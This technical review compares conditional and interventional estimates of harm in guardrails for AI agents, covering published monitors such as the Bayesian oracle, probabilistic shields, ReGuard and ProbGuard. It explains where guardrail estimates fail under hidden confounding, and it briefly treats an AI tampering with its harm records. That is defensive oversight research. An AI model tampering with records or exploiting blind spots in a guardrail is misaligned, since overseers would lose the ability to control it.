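# Conditional and Interventional Estimates of Harm in AI Guardrails

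## What does a guardrail estimate, and what are the two ways to condition on an action?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A guardrail is a procedure that checks each action the agent proposes, together with its context, and decides whether the agent may carry it out. Some guardrails apply fixed rules. Others estimate how likely the action is to end in harm and block it when the estimate is too high. For these guardrails, "the probability of harm given the action" can mean either how often harm occurs in the cases where someone took that action, or how often harm would occur if something imposed the action, regardless of what would normally have led to it. The two numbers differ when the people who chose the action in the past had information that is not available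 to the guardrail.

Two recent designs show what information a guardrail can work with. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a prompted model receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and a candidate action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, it does not run, and the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) also receives the earlier steps, because an action that looks harmless by itself may complete a dangerous sequence. It outputs pass, hold or block.

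*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a probabilistic guardrail in general terms. Harm, H, is a yes-or-no event that someone has specified in advance, possibly in ordinary language. The guardrail estimates the probability of H for an action, a, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The context, c, is everything the guardrail can see when it judges the action: the instruction, the screen and the history so far. Some designs compare options instead of judging one alone. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures predicted harm against that of giving no answer. These designs also need a probability of harm for each option.

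### Seeing and doing

Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, explains the two meanings with a barometer. A low reading is a reason to expect a storm, but not if someone squeezed the barometer to lower it. Ordinary conditional probability has only one expression for both cases, P(storm | reading = x), and it cannot be right for both. Pearl therefore uses the do-operator to mark a variable that someone sets deliberately. P(storm | do(reading = x)) is the probability of a storm when someone forces the reading to x.

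Computing with the do-operator requires a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In an introduction to causal models on the Alignment Forum, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a lawn sprinkler with an arrow to the greenness of the grass. Every variable has a mechanism, a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it (its parents). Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. For example, turning the sprinkler on replaces its probability of being on with certainty, which removes every arrow into the sprinkler from the graph. Hammond and colleagues add that the joint distribution alone does not determine the result of an intervention.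 A table of how often running sprinklers and green grass occur together is consistent with an arrow in either direction, so without the graph we can't tell which mechanism to replace.

In a guardrail's causal graph, the action has an arrow to harm, and the context may influence both. The problem is a hidden confounder, U, which the guardrail cannot observe and which affects both the action someone chooses and whether harm follows. The selection policy, P(a | u), is the rule by which a person or agent chooses an action given what they know. Imposing the action cuts the arrow from U to a, so U keeps its usual distribution. Observing the action leaves that arrow in place, so the action carries information about U.

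Suppose that U covers every hidden common cause, and fix one context, so that c can drop out of the notation. The two estimates are then

P(H | a) = Σ_u P(H | a, u) P(u | a)

P(H | do(a)) = Σ_u P(H | a, u) P(u)

where Σ_u adds up over the possible values of U. The harm rates P(H | a, u) are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. The conditional estimate, P(H | a), weights each hidden situation by how common it is among the cases where someone took the action. The interventional estimate, P(H | do(a)), weights it by how common it is altogether.

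*A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives the most extreme case of the difference between the two estimates. A hidden cause U equals 1 with probability p, the action and the outcome both copy U, and the action has no effect on anything. Observing the action makes the outcome certain, but imposing it leaves the probability of the outcome at p. The inequality is classical, as Sargsyan says, and it now also has a machine-checked proof in the proof language Agda.

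### A worked example: deleting old backups

For example, a guardrail for an agent that manages storage must judge a proposal to delete an old backup. It has the records of human operators who did the same job. Harm here is the permanent loss of data that somebody needs. The operators usually checked for a fresh copy of the data before deleting anything, but neither the records nor the guardrail's inputs include the result. So U is whether a fresh copy exists.

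A fresh copy exists half the time. Operators delete with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it does not. Deletion leads to harm with probability 0.01 if there is a fresh copy and 0.6 if there is none. In 10,000 situations the expected counts are these:

| | Fresh copy | No fresh copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Deletions by operators | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
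| Harms after those deletions | 45 | 300 | 345 |
| Harms if someone deleted in every situation | 50 | 3,000 | 3,050 |

Nine tenths of the deletions on record happened with a fresh copy in place, so P(fresh copy | a) = 0.9, and

P(H | a) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.069.

If something imposes the deletion, the fresh copy is there only half the time, and

P(H | do(a)) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.305.

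With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the conditional estimate passes the deletion and one that uses the interventional estimate blocks it.

The correct forecast is 0.069 for the next deletion by the same operators, working in the same way. It is 0.305 for an agent that is told to free disk space and cannot find out whether a fresh copy exists, because its deletions are independent of U. Both estimates are too low for some agents. If an agent deleted with probability 0.1 when a fresh copy existed and 0.9 when none did, 54.1 per cent of its deletions would end in harm. The interventional estimate averages over hidden situations, so it is not a worst case. How much an agent's proposal reveals about those situations depends on the agent and cannot be determined from the operators' records.

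### The gap between the two estimates

The difference has a simple formula. Bayes' rule gives P(u | a) = P(a | u) P(u) / P(a). Putting this into the conditional estimate turns it into

P(H | a) = Σ_u P(H | a, u) P(a | u) P(u) / P(a),

which is the average, over U, of the product of the harm rate and the choice probability, divided by P(a). The interventional estimate is the average of the harm rate alone, and the average of the choice probability is P(a). The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so subtraction gives

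P(H | a) − P(H | do(a)) = Cov(P(H | a, U), P(a | U)) / P(a).

In the backup example, the average product is 0.5 × (0.01 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.0345, and the product of the averages is 0.305 × 0.5 = 0.1525. The covariance is the difference, −0.118. Dividing it by P(a) = 0.5 gives −0.236, which equals 0.069 − 0.305.

The covariance is negative when people tend to take the action where it is safe, so the conditional estimate understates the harm of imposing it. Careful, well-informed operators produce this pattern, and a guardrail that learns from them may learn that dangerous actions are harmless. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the same problem in risk scores for human decisions. Where past decision-makers gave a protective treatment to the riskiest cases, the untreated cases on record are the mild ones, and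 a model fitted to them underestimates the risk of leaving a case untreated.

A positive covariance means that people tend to take the action where things are already going badly, so the conditional estimate overstates harm. Suppose a database is failing a tenth of the time, and operators restart it with probability 0.8 when it is failing and 0.05 when it is healthy. A restart causes data loss with probability 0.3 if the database is failing and 0.01 if it is healthy. The conditional estimate is then about 0.196 and the interventional one 0.039. With a threshold of 0.1, this reverses the decisions in the backup case, since a guardrail using the conditional estimate blocks the restart and one using the interventional estimate allows it. If the agent restarts databases for the same reasons as the operators did, almost a fifth of the restarts allowed under the interventional estimate will end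 in data loss.

Confounding can also reverse the ranking of two actions. In *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018) cite a well-known example in which kidney stone treatment A has a higher recovery rate than treatment B among patients with small stones and among those with large stones, but a lower rate overall. This happens because doctors gave treatment A mostly to patients with large stones, who are less likely to recover under either treatment. A guardrail that used overall recovery rates would rank B above A, even though A is the better treatment for both groups.

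More data does not shrink the gap. A log ten times as long from the same operators would only estimate the same 0.069 more precisely. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives an identity of the same form for surveys. The mean of a large but unrepresentative sample differs from the population mean by the covariance between being in the sample and the quantity under study, divided by the sampled fraction. The operators' deletions are such a sample, drawn from all the situations in which someone could have deleted. The rarity of the action also matters little. If the operators had deleted a tenth as often in both hidden situations, the covariance and P(a) would each have been a tenth as large, and the gap would still be −0.236. The gap depends on how many times more likely the operators are to act in one hidden situation than in the other.

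### When the two estimates agree

The covariance is zero if either the harm rate or the choice probability does not vary with U. A designer has little control over the harm rate but can remove the variation in the choice probability within a context.

The most direct solution is to add U, whether a fresh copy exists, to the guardrail's context. The conditional and interventional estimates are then both 0.01 when there is a fresh copy and 0.6 when there is none. The guardrail passes the deletion if a fresh copy exists and blocks it otherwise, which is better than either of the blanket decisions above.

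The general condition is the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a route through the graph between the action and the harm that begins with an arrow into the action, such as a ← U → H. As *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) sets it out, a set of variables X meets the criterion if holding X fixed closes every such path and X includes nothing that the action affects. Then P(H | do(a), x) = P(H | a, x) for each value x, and averaging gives the back-door adjustment formula

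P(H | do(a)) = Σ_x P(H | a, x) P(x).

In the kidney-stone example, X is the size of the stone. Pearl derives a special case that is easier to apply. Once we know all the direct causes of an action, the forecast is the same whether someone imposed the action or merely observed it.

Schulte and Poupart (2024) build on this in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. They call a set of observed variables "action sufficient" if it includes all the direct causes of the action, and prove that conditional and interventional probabilities are then equal. They argue that this condition holds in online reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, because the agent bases its exploratory actions on its own observations. The condition is not guaranteed to hold when an agent learns offline from records of someone else's behaviour.

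Their example is a player who shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and who scores only if the goalkeeper is also unfit. The player is healthy half the time, and the goalkeeper is fit half the time. A coach who cannot see whether the player is healthy finds that his shots from close range go in half the time. If the coach ordered him to shoot from close range whether or not he was healthy, the shot would go in a quarter of the time. The player knows whether he is healthy, and when he is, both figures are one half. A guardrail trained on human operators' records is in the coach's position, as is one trained on the agent's own records if the agent reads files or remembers conversations that the guardrail does not receive.

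Coston and her co-authors use the term runtime confounding for an intermediate case, in which the records contain the confounder but the predictor cannot use it at the moment of decision. Their example is a child-abuse hotline, where the staff who screen calls act on what the caller says, and existing software stores the call but cannot process it in time to inform a risk score. The remedy is first to fit a model on the cases where someone took the action, predicting the outcome from everything on record, including the confounder. The second stage averages those predictions over the confounder for each combination of the factors that will be visible at runtime. In the backup example, an audit that established afterwards which deletions had a fresh copy would yield the rates 0.01 and 0.6, and an audit of the remaining situations would yield the equal weights. The guardrail could then use 0.305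 without checking for a fresh copy. Coston and her co-authors point out that guessing the confounder from the visible factors at runtime does not achieve this, because the guess adds no information to those factors.

The effect can occasionally be computed even when the confounder is not in the data. Pearl shows this for smoking and lung cancer with a hidden genetic factor behind both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the genetic factor does not affect the tar directly, then measurements of smoking, tar and cancer are enough. Where a hidden factor affects both the action and the harm and no such intermediate measurement exists, the interventional estimate cannot in general be computed from the records. For example, the backup records contain a deletion rate of 0.5 and a harm rate of 0.069 after deletion. The records would be the same if operators had decided by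 coin toss and every deletion had carried a 0.069 risk of harm, in which case the interventional estimate would also be 0.069. Without further assumptions, such data can only narrow the estimate to a range.

Randomising the action is the other way to make the estimates agree. If a coin flip decides whether to delete, the choice probability is the same in every hidden situation and the covariance vanishes. This works only if the odds are the same in every case. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021) gives a counterexample in which a lottery decides every case independently, but cases that would have outcome 1 under treatment receive it with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.75. Half of all cases would have outcome 1 under treatment, but only 40 per cent of the treated ones do, so if outcome 1 is harm, the conditional estimate is too low. For a guardrail, the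 practical limits on randomising are a more serious obstacle. Lu and colleagues list safety, law and ethics among the limits on randomised trials, and few organisations would delete backups at random to measure the resulting losses.

Most guardrails therefore rely on the assumption that the context contains every common cause, which the records cannot confirm. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this assumption "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions", because it concerns what would have happened if people had chosen otherwise. It can still be checked indirectly. For example, studies of older people had found that influenza vaccination greatly reduced hospitalisation and death, but later research found an even larger apparent benefit before the influenza season, when the vaccine could have done little. This points to a hidden difference between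 those who got vaccinated and those who did not. A guardrail's designer could likewise check whether the sites where operators deleted backups were already losing less data in the week before the deletion. If they were, the designer would have reason to suspect that the context omits a common cause, but finding no such difference would not prove that the context is complete.

### Every action in every kind of situation

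Even a complete context is not enough to estimate harm if nobody ever tried the action in some of the situations it covers. Each action of interest must have had a probability above zero in every kind of situation, a requirement statisticians call positivity, or overlap. Suppose the operators had never deleted a backup without a fresh copy. The recorded harm rate after deletion would then be a reassuring 0.01, but the records would contain no information about deletion in the half of situations without a fresh copy. The interventional estimate could be anything from 0.005 to 0.505. The conditional estimate has the same weakness once the context includes U, since P(H | a, no fresh copy) would be zero divided by zero. In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that conditioning on a state and an action gives transition probabilities only if that pair has non-zero probability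 under the theory in question.

Following the advice to put more into the context can make this requirement harder to meet. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, observe that a richer set of variables makes a hidden confounder less likely but also comes closer to predicting who took which action. They prove a bound that can serve as a test. If each of two actions has probability at least η in every context, no classifier can predict the choice from the context with accuracy above 1 − η. So if a model predicts from the context with 99% accuracy whether an operator will delete, there must be contexts in which one of the two choices had a probability of 1% or less. The problem is presumably worse with agents that respond to the same input in nearly the same way every time.

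A language-model agent's context is largely text, and causal effects are hard to estimate when the confounders are buried in long text. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study medical records in which doctors' notes contain confounders that the structured fields omit. In a simulation, they let treatment depend on a single hidden factor with ample overlap, then replaced that factor with many noisy stand-ins to mimic a long note in which one relevant fact is scattered among irrelevant words. As the number of stand-ins grew, the estimated treatment probabilities moved towards 0 and 1, and more of them crossed the cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.97. The effect was still identifiable (computable from the distribution of the data given the causal structure), but estimates of it became unstable. Zhang and Cai therefore train a selector to keep only a small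 set of words that carry the confounding information. A guardrail that reads an agent's whole transcript seems to need something similar.

### Variables that make the estimate worse

Conditioning on some variables can bias an estimate even when data are plentiful. The simplest case is a variable that the action affects. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of a treatment that keeps weak patients alive. Comparing only survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is, because the treated group still includes weak patients who would have died without it. A guardrail evaluates an action before execution, when its consequences are not yet available, but the training data can contain them. For example, records that cover only machines still running a week later are a sample selected by the result of the action.

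Including a variable that predates the action in the context can also create a bias where there was none. For example, suppose a storage alert goes off when a disk is nearly full or when it is failing. Each condition holds a fifth of the time, independently of the other. Operators delete backups with probability 0.9 if the disk is nearly full and 0.1 otherwise, and deletion ends in harm with probability 0.5 if the disk is failing and 0.01 otherwise. Nothing affects both deletion and harm, so without the alert in the context, the conditional and interventional estimates are both 0.108. If the context includes the fact that the alert has gone off, the conditional estimate is 0.140 and the interventional estimate is 0.282. The conditional estimate is lower because an operator who deletes has probably seen a nearly full disk, which explains the alert and so makes a failing disk less likely.

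The alert is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others, and conditioning on a collider makes its causes statistically dependent. This pattern is called M-bias, after the shape of the graph. Conditioning on one of the causes as well removes this bias, so the two estimates agree again if the guardrail also has data on whether the disk is nearly full.

A variable that influences only the choice creates no bias by itself, but including it can amplify existing bias. Suppose some of the deletions on record followed a fixed timetable, and the rest came from operators who had looked for a fresh copy. When the two kinds are mixed, the timetabled deletions weaken the link between deletion and the operators' hidden knowledge. Once the context separates them, an unscheduled deletion reflects that knowledge alone, and the gap is wider for such deletions than for the mixture. *A First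 Course in Causal Inference* shows the effect in a simulation with a million cases, a hidden confounder and a true effect of zero. The estimated effect is 0.333 without the extra variable and 0.501 with it. When the variable's influence on the choice is ten times as strong, adding it moves the estimate from 0.01, which is almost right, to 0.5. The result is less general outside linear models. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) finds nonlinear cases in which including such a variable reduces the bias.

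The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin recommended adjusting for everything measured before the treatment, and Pearl offered M-bias and bias amplification as counterexamples. In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, Ding and Miratrix (2014) found that M-bias in linear models tends to be small compared with the bias from ordinary confounding. Slight departures from the exact M-shape, such as a collider that is also a confounder, strengthen the case for including the variable. They favour including a doubtful variable in most cases, although their conclusion does not cover variables that influence only the choice. This suggests that a guardrail should give priority to facts that predate the action and affect harm, such as whether a fresh copy exists. Adjusting for such a fact removes bias if it also influenced the choice, and usually makes the estimate more precise if it did not.

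## Which estimate do published guardrail designs use?

Published designs rarely state whether they treat an action as observed or as imposed, and the formula alone may not show which. The two estimates can also coincide, so it matters who chose the actions in the data and what they knew. The Bayesian oracle of 2024 uses a conditional estimate, and a 2026 design by some of the same researchers uses an interventional one. When a guardrail learns from simulated or recorded runs, which estimate it uses depends on how those runs were produced.

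### The Bayesian oracle

Bengio and colleagues presented the Bayesian oracle at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their guardrail has a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory, τ, is a probability distribution over everything the guardrail might observe. Each starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior probability by giving more weight to theories that predicted the data well. The list includes the true theory, τ*, but the guardrail cannot identify it.

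In the interpretation that Bengio and colleagues work out, an agent acts in a fully observed environment. Each observation records a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and a reward r. A theory covers how often each state occurs, how actions change states, and the behaviour policy, which is the selection policy of whoever produced the data. To find out what an action leads to, the guardrail conditions this joint distribution on s and a. The probability of harm is then

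P(H | s, a, τ) = Σ_{s′, r} P_τ(s′, r | s, a) P(H | s′),

where P(H | s′) is the probability that the next state counts as harmful.

This is a conditional estimate, which equals the interventional one in a fully observed environment because s includes everything that could influence both the action and the next state. But the bounds do not require the guardrail to see the full state. If s omits whether a fresh copy exists, as in the backup example, the same formula gives 0.069 for the deletion instead of the interventional 0.305.

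Finding the true theory would not correct this. The true theory of the backup records includes the operators' habit of checking for a fresh copy, and its correct conditional estimate is 0.069. The first of the two bounds below also assumes that no two theories are the same distribution. It therefore treats the true account and the coin-toss account, in which every deletion carries the same risk, as one theory, even though they give different risks for imposed deletions.

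### Two bounds on the probability of harm

The simplest estimate averages the harm probabilities of all theories, weighted by their posteriors. This average can underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the vote of a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory but may be in the minority. Always using the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every action. Both bounds therefore rely on theories that are pessimistic but still plausible.

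Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Let x be the context together with the proposed action, and D the data. The guardrail selects the theory τ̃ with the largest product P(τ | D) P(H | x, τ, D). Once there is enough data,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D).

In the proof, the true theory has the highest posterior once there is enough data. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Since the selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no higher, its harm probability must be at least as high. For example, if the true theory has posterior 0.7 and predicts harm with probability 0.05, and its only rival has posterior 0.3 and predicts 0.4, the products are 0.035 and 0.12, so the guardrail uses the rival's 0.4. Bengio and colleagues do not calculate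 how much data is enough, so the proposition cannot be used to check whether the bound already holds.

Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independence, which an agent's own history violates because each action depends on earlier results. The true theory may then never reach the top of the ranking, but its posterior is unlikely to collapse. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 and α = 0.1, it keeps the first two, since 0.3 is a third of 0.9 but 0.06 is only a sixteenth of 0.96. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories in this set, I^α:

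P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max_{τ ∈ I^α} P(H | x, τ, D).

If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, this holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is so cautious that theories with almost no support can still block an action.

The left-hand side of both inequalities is the conditional probability of harm under the true theory. The bounds protect against relying on the wrong theory, but not against a hidden confounder that the true theory averages over. The proofs would also work with an interventional probability instead if each theory defined one.

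The second setting no longer requires theories to be distinct distributions, so theories that predict the same observations can still disagree about harm. Bengio and colleagues use this to analyse tampering. Under one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and under another it means that the system has recorded harm. While the recording works, the data cannot distinguish these theories, and for small enough α both very probably stay in the credible set. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering with the records if the first theory counts it as harm.

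In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power would bring such estimates closer to the exact posterior, without requiring unlimited data. That would reduce the approximation error, but the target would still be a conditional probability. Bengio lists turning a safety specification in ordinary language into something that can be assigned a probability as an open problem, and proposes treating statements as random variables that support causal reasoning.

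### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. There were ten arms, each with ten visible features that were either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of counted features it had, and rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a limit set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 steps. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety.

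Four guardrails rejected any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a threshold, C. Two used the bounds, one used the posterior average, and the fourth, a "cheating" guardrail, used the true theory. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail reduced deaths almost to zero when C was small, but deaths were common at C = 0.1. Small risks add up even with a perfectly informed guardrail, so 25 actions that each carry a 0.1 risk end in an explosion about 93% of the time. The posterior average produced no deaths at small values of C and many at larger ones. It generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

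The behavior of the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it relied almost entirely on the most probable theory and rarely rejected anything. The agent then earned more, up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce its reward. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3, whose independence assumption fails in this setting, was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail at low α. In a separate check on arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the Proposition 4.5 estimate was usually too low when α was large.

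The experiment cannot show whether a guardrail should use conditional or interventional estimates, because the two are equal in this setup. The agent bases its choice on the visible features and past rewards, and the guardrail sees both. Given both, the probability of picking an arm does not depend on the hidden list, so the choice gives no further information about it. All four guardrails would have made the same decisions with interventional estimates.

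The conditional and interventional estimates would differ only if the agent had information that the guardrail lacks. Suppose an arm explodes with probability 0.02 or 0.30, and the guardrail considers both cases equally likely. An agent with some information about which case holds picks the arm with probability 0.2 in the safer case and 0.8 in the more dangerous one, because high rewards cause explosions. The interventional estimate is 0.16 and the conditional estimate is 0.244, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the arm under the interventional estimate and block it under the conditional one.

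### LawZero's predictor

The nonprofit LawZero is developing a "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict the world without pursuing goals in it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using this system to examine the actions, responses and history of other AI systems and to block what may cause harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the technical design in their 2026 paper on a "disinterested" predictor.

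The predictor, Q, estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior over causal models, which imply answers about interventions as well as observations. Training never rewards the predictor for how its answers affect the world.

Interventions enter the design because a released answer can change the events it is about. Requirement 3.28 calls for training the predictor to answer queries of the form

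Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

where Q̃ stands for what the system actually releases. The expression is the probability of y in context x if the system releases the value q as its answer to the query about a given b. According to Remark 3.29, adding the do-term may change the predictor's beliefs about future variables but not about past ones. The past consists of the training data, the causal models and whatever could have caused the data.

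In the backup example, imposing the deletion should likewise leave the probability of a fresh copy at 0.5. A copy made after the training data ended would count as a future variable under the paper's definition, so its probability could change under the remark alone. It stays fixed in the causal model because an intervention affects only what is downstream of it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with statements in do-notation generated from sampled parts of causal models, and with small staged cases in which a released prediction affects the outcome. They also require that a minimum share of training go to interventional questions about harm. They leave adding do-expressions to the paper's formal language, as well as empirical tests, to later work.

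Even a predictor that represents interventions needs data that can distinguish between causal models. The two accounts of the backup records, checking for copies and tossing a coin, fit those records equally well. If the accounts had equal prior probabilities, they would remain equally probable, and the estimate for an imposed deletion would be the average of 0.305 and 0.069, which is 0.187.

The guardrail rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Definition 5.9 measures the increase in the log-odds of harm:

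Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain))},

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). Under Definition 5.11, the system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold. Log-odds make a given increase count for more when harm is otherwise rare. If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.03, Δ is about 1.12, but a rise from 0.30 to 0.32 gives only 0.09. The comparison presumes that withholding is the cautious option.

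The value q must account for the effects of releasing it. For example, a price forecast should still be the predictor's forecast after the market reacts to it. The system searches for a value that meets this condition, at least approximately, before it applies the harm rule.

Definitions 5.9 and 5.11 apply to the predictor's own releases. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic systems built on the predictor out of scope, and LawZero describes such extensions as current research. A guardrail for an agent would need to use do(action) instead of do(release) and compare each action with a safe default action.

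This gap is substantial because hidden confounding is more likely for an agent's actions than for the predictor's releases. Explicit code uses the query, the context and the predictor's estimates to decide whether to release an answer, and the design requires people to audit the code's criteria. An agent, however, may propose an action because of a file or message that the guardrail never receives. The paper gives its interventional rule for releases, where the two estimates are less likely to differ.

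### Shields built on a transition model

Probabilistic shielding comes from reinforcement learning. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, describe the environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. For each action, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if

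δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

If δ = 0.2 and the safest action has a risk of 0.01, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.05. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

Transition probabilities are supposed to describe what follows an action regardless of who selects it or why. If a shield's model gets them right, its estimate is interventional. But part of the model may come from observation. For their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, Jansen and colleagues counted how often the other moving agents made each move while the controlled agent was in a given zone, such as near or far, and used these frequencies as transition probabilities. The frequencies are conditional on the agent's position. They are correct for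 an imposed position only if nothing hidden influenced both where the agent was and how the others moved.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for agents trained with a shield, provided the designer knows the safety-relevant part of the transition model. Other designs learn the transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) starts with a known map of which states can follow which and estimates the probabilities while the agent explores. The shield may be conservative at first and adapts as the estimates become more precise. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled transitions to find a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. Its experiments show that shields based on single best estimates can violate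 the safety requirement.

Such sets account for limited data but not for hidden confounding. In the backup records, 345 harms in 5,000 deletions give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.062 to 0.076, far below the interventional value of 0.305. This problem would arise if a designer built a shield from records of better-informed operators instead of from the agent's own exploration.

### Guardrails that learn from runs

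For most language-model agents, nobody has a transition model, so some guardrails learn from the outcomes of complete runs. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail called ReGuard in a simulator. A margin function, ℓ, measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. ReGuard estimates how close to failure the system will come if the agent takes the proposed action and the best fallback then takes over:

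Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]}, with V(z) = max_a Q(z, a).

Here z is the guardrail's representation of the text it has read so far, and s′ and z′ are the next state and representation. If the result is zero or below, ReGuard replaces the action with the fallback.

The guardrail from Pandya and colleagues estimates a margin instead of a probability, but the estimate is still interventional. During training, the learner chose actions based on the same text the guardrail reads, and the simulator carried them out, so the choices did not depend on information hidden from the guardrail. Pandya and colleagues placed one trained guardrail around three language-model agents of different sizes, and it raised each agent's success rate in simulated driving. An interventional estimate can transfer between agents in this way because it does not depend on why an agent proposes an action, but for the same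 reason it cannot use anything the proposal reveals.

When ReGuard itself chose every driving action, 77.3% of runs reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. With a guardrail that had direct access to the true state, 85.2% reached the goal safely and 13.2% failed. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, and flagged only 56% of the actions after which its fallback could not prevent failure. In a shopping task, it kept the cart under a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points, as did GPT-4o without special training. The method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks don't have one.

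Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use recorded runs of the agent they want to monitor. They reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and count how often one combination follows another. The result is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state alone. It has no variable for the action. In terms of actions, its transition probabilities are

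P(s′ | s) = Σ_a P(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

so they combine what the agent usually does with what usually follows. The guardrail then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current state onwards. If this is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, for example, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

This is a forecast of the agent carrying on as usual, not either of the two estimates for a proposed action. A safe and a dangerous proposal made in the same state receive the same number. The forecast can still be useful. In household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the task completion achieved without monitoring. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. However, Wang and Wei collect the runs before deployment and do not update them. If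 the warnings change the agent's behaviour, or the operator switches to another model, the chain describes a selection policy that is no longer in use.

Other guardrails have a language model predict the consequences of a proposed action. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate computers. It is hard to tell whether such a model's estimates are conditional or interventional, because much of its training text presumably describes actions that people chose for reasons the text omits.

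Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured the accuracy of such predictions on recorded runs. They scored the prediction for each action against the rest of the recording, which includes the same agent's later choices. High accuracy on this test shows that a model can forecast what follows when that agent takes the action, but it does not show that the forecast would hold if something else imposed the action.

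In live tests on digital workflows, blocking actions based on predictions made all four tested agents safer. Qwen3.5-27B went from 76.81 to 85.10 on a 100-point scale of adherence to safety rules, but its score fell to 73.40 when it received the predictions only as advice. Results on household tasks were mixed. With blocking, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.38% to 32.98% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell from 28.29% to 21.15% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Some of the safety gains persisted when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions. A guardrail can therefore reduce harm without correctly estimating either the conditional or the interventional probability, and we can't tell which one it estimates from a good safety record.

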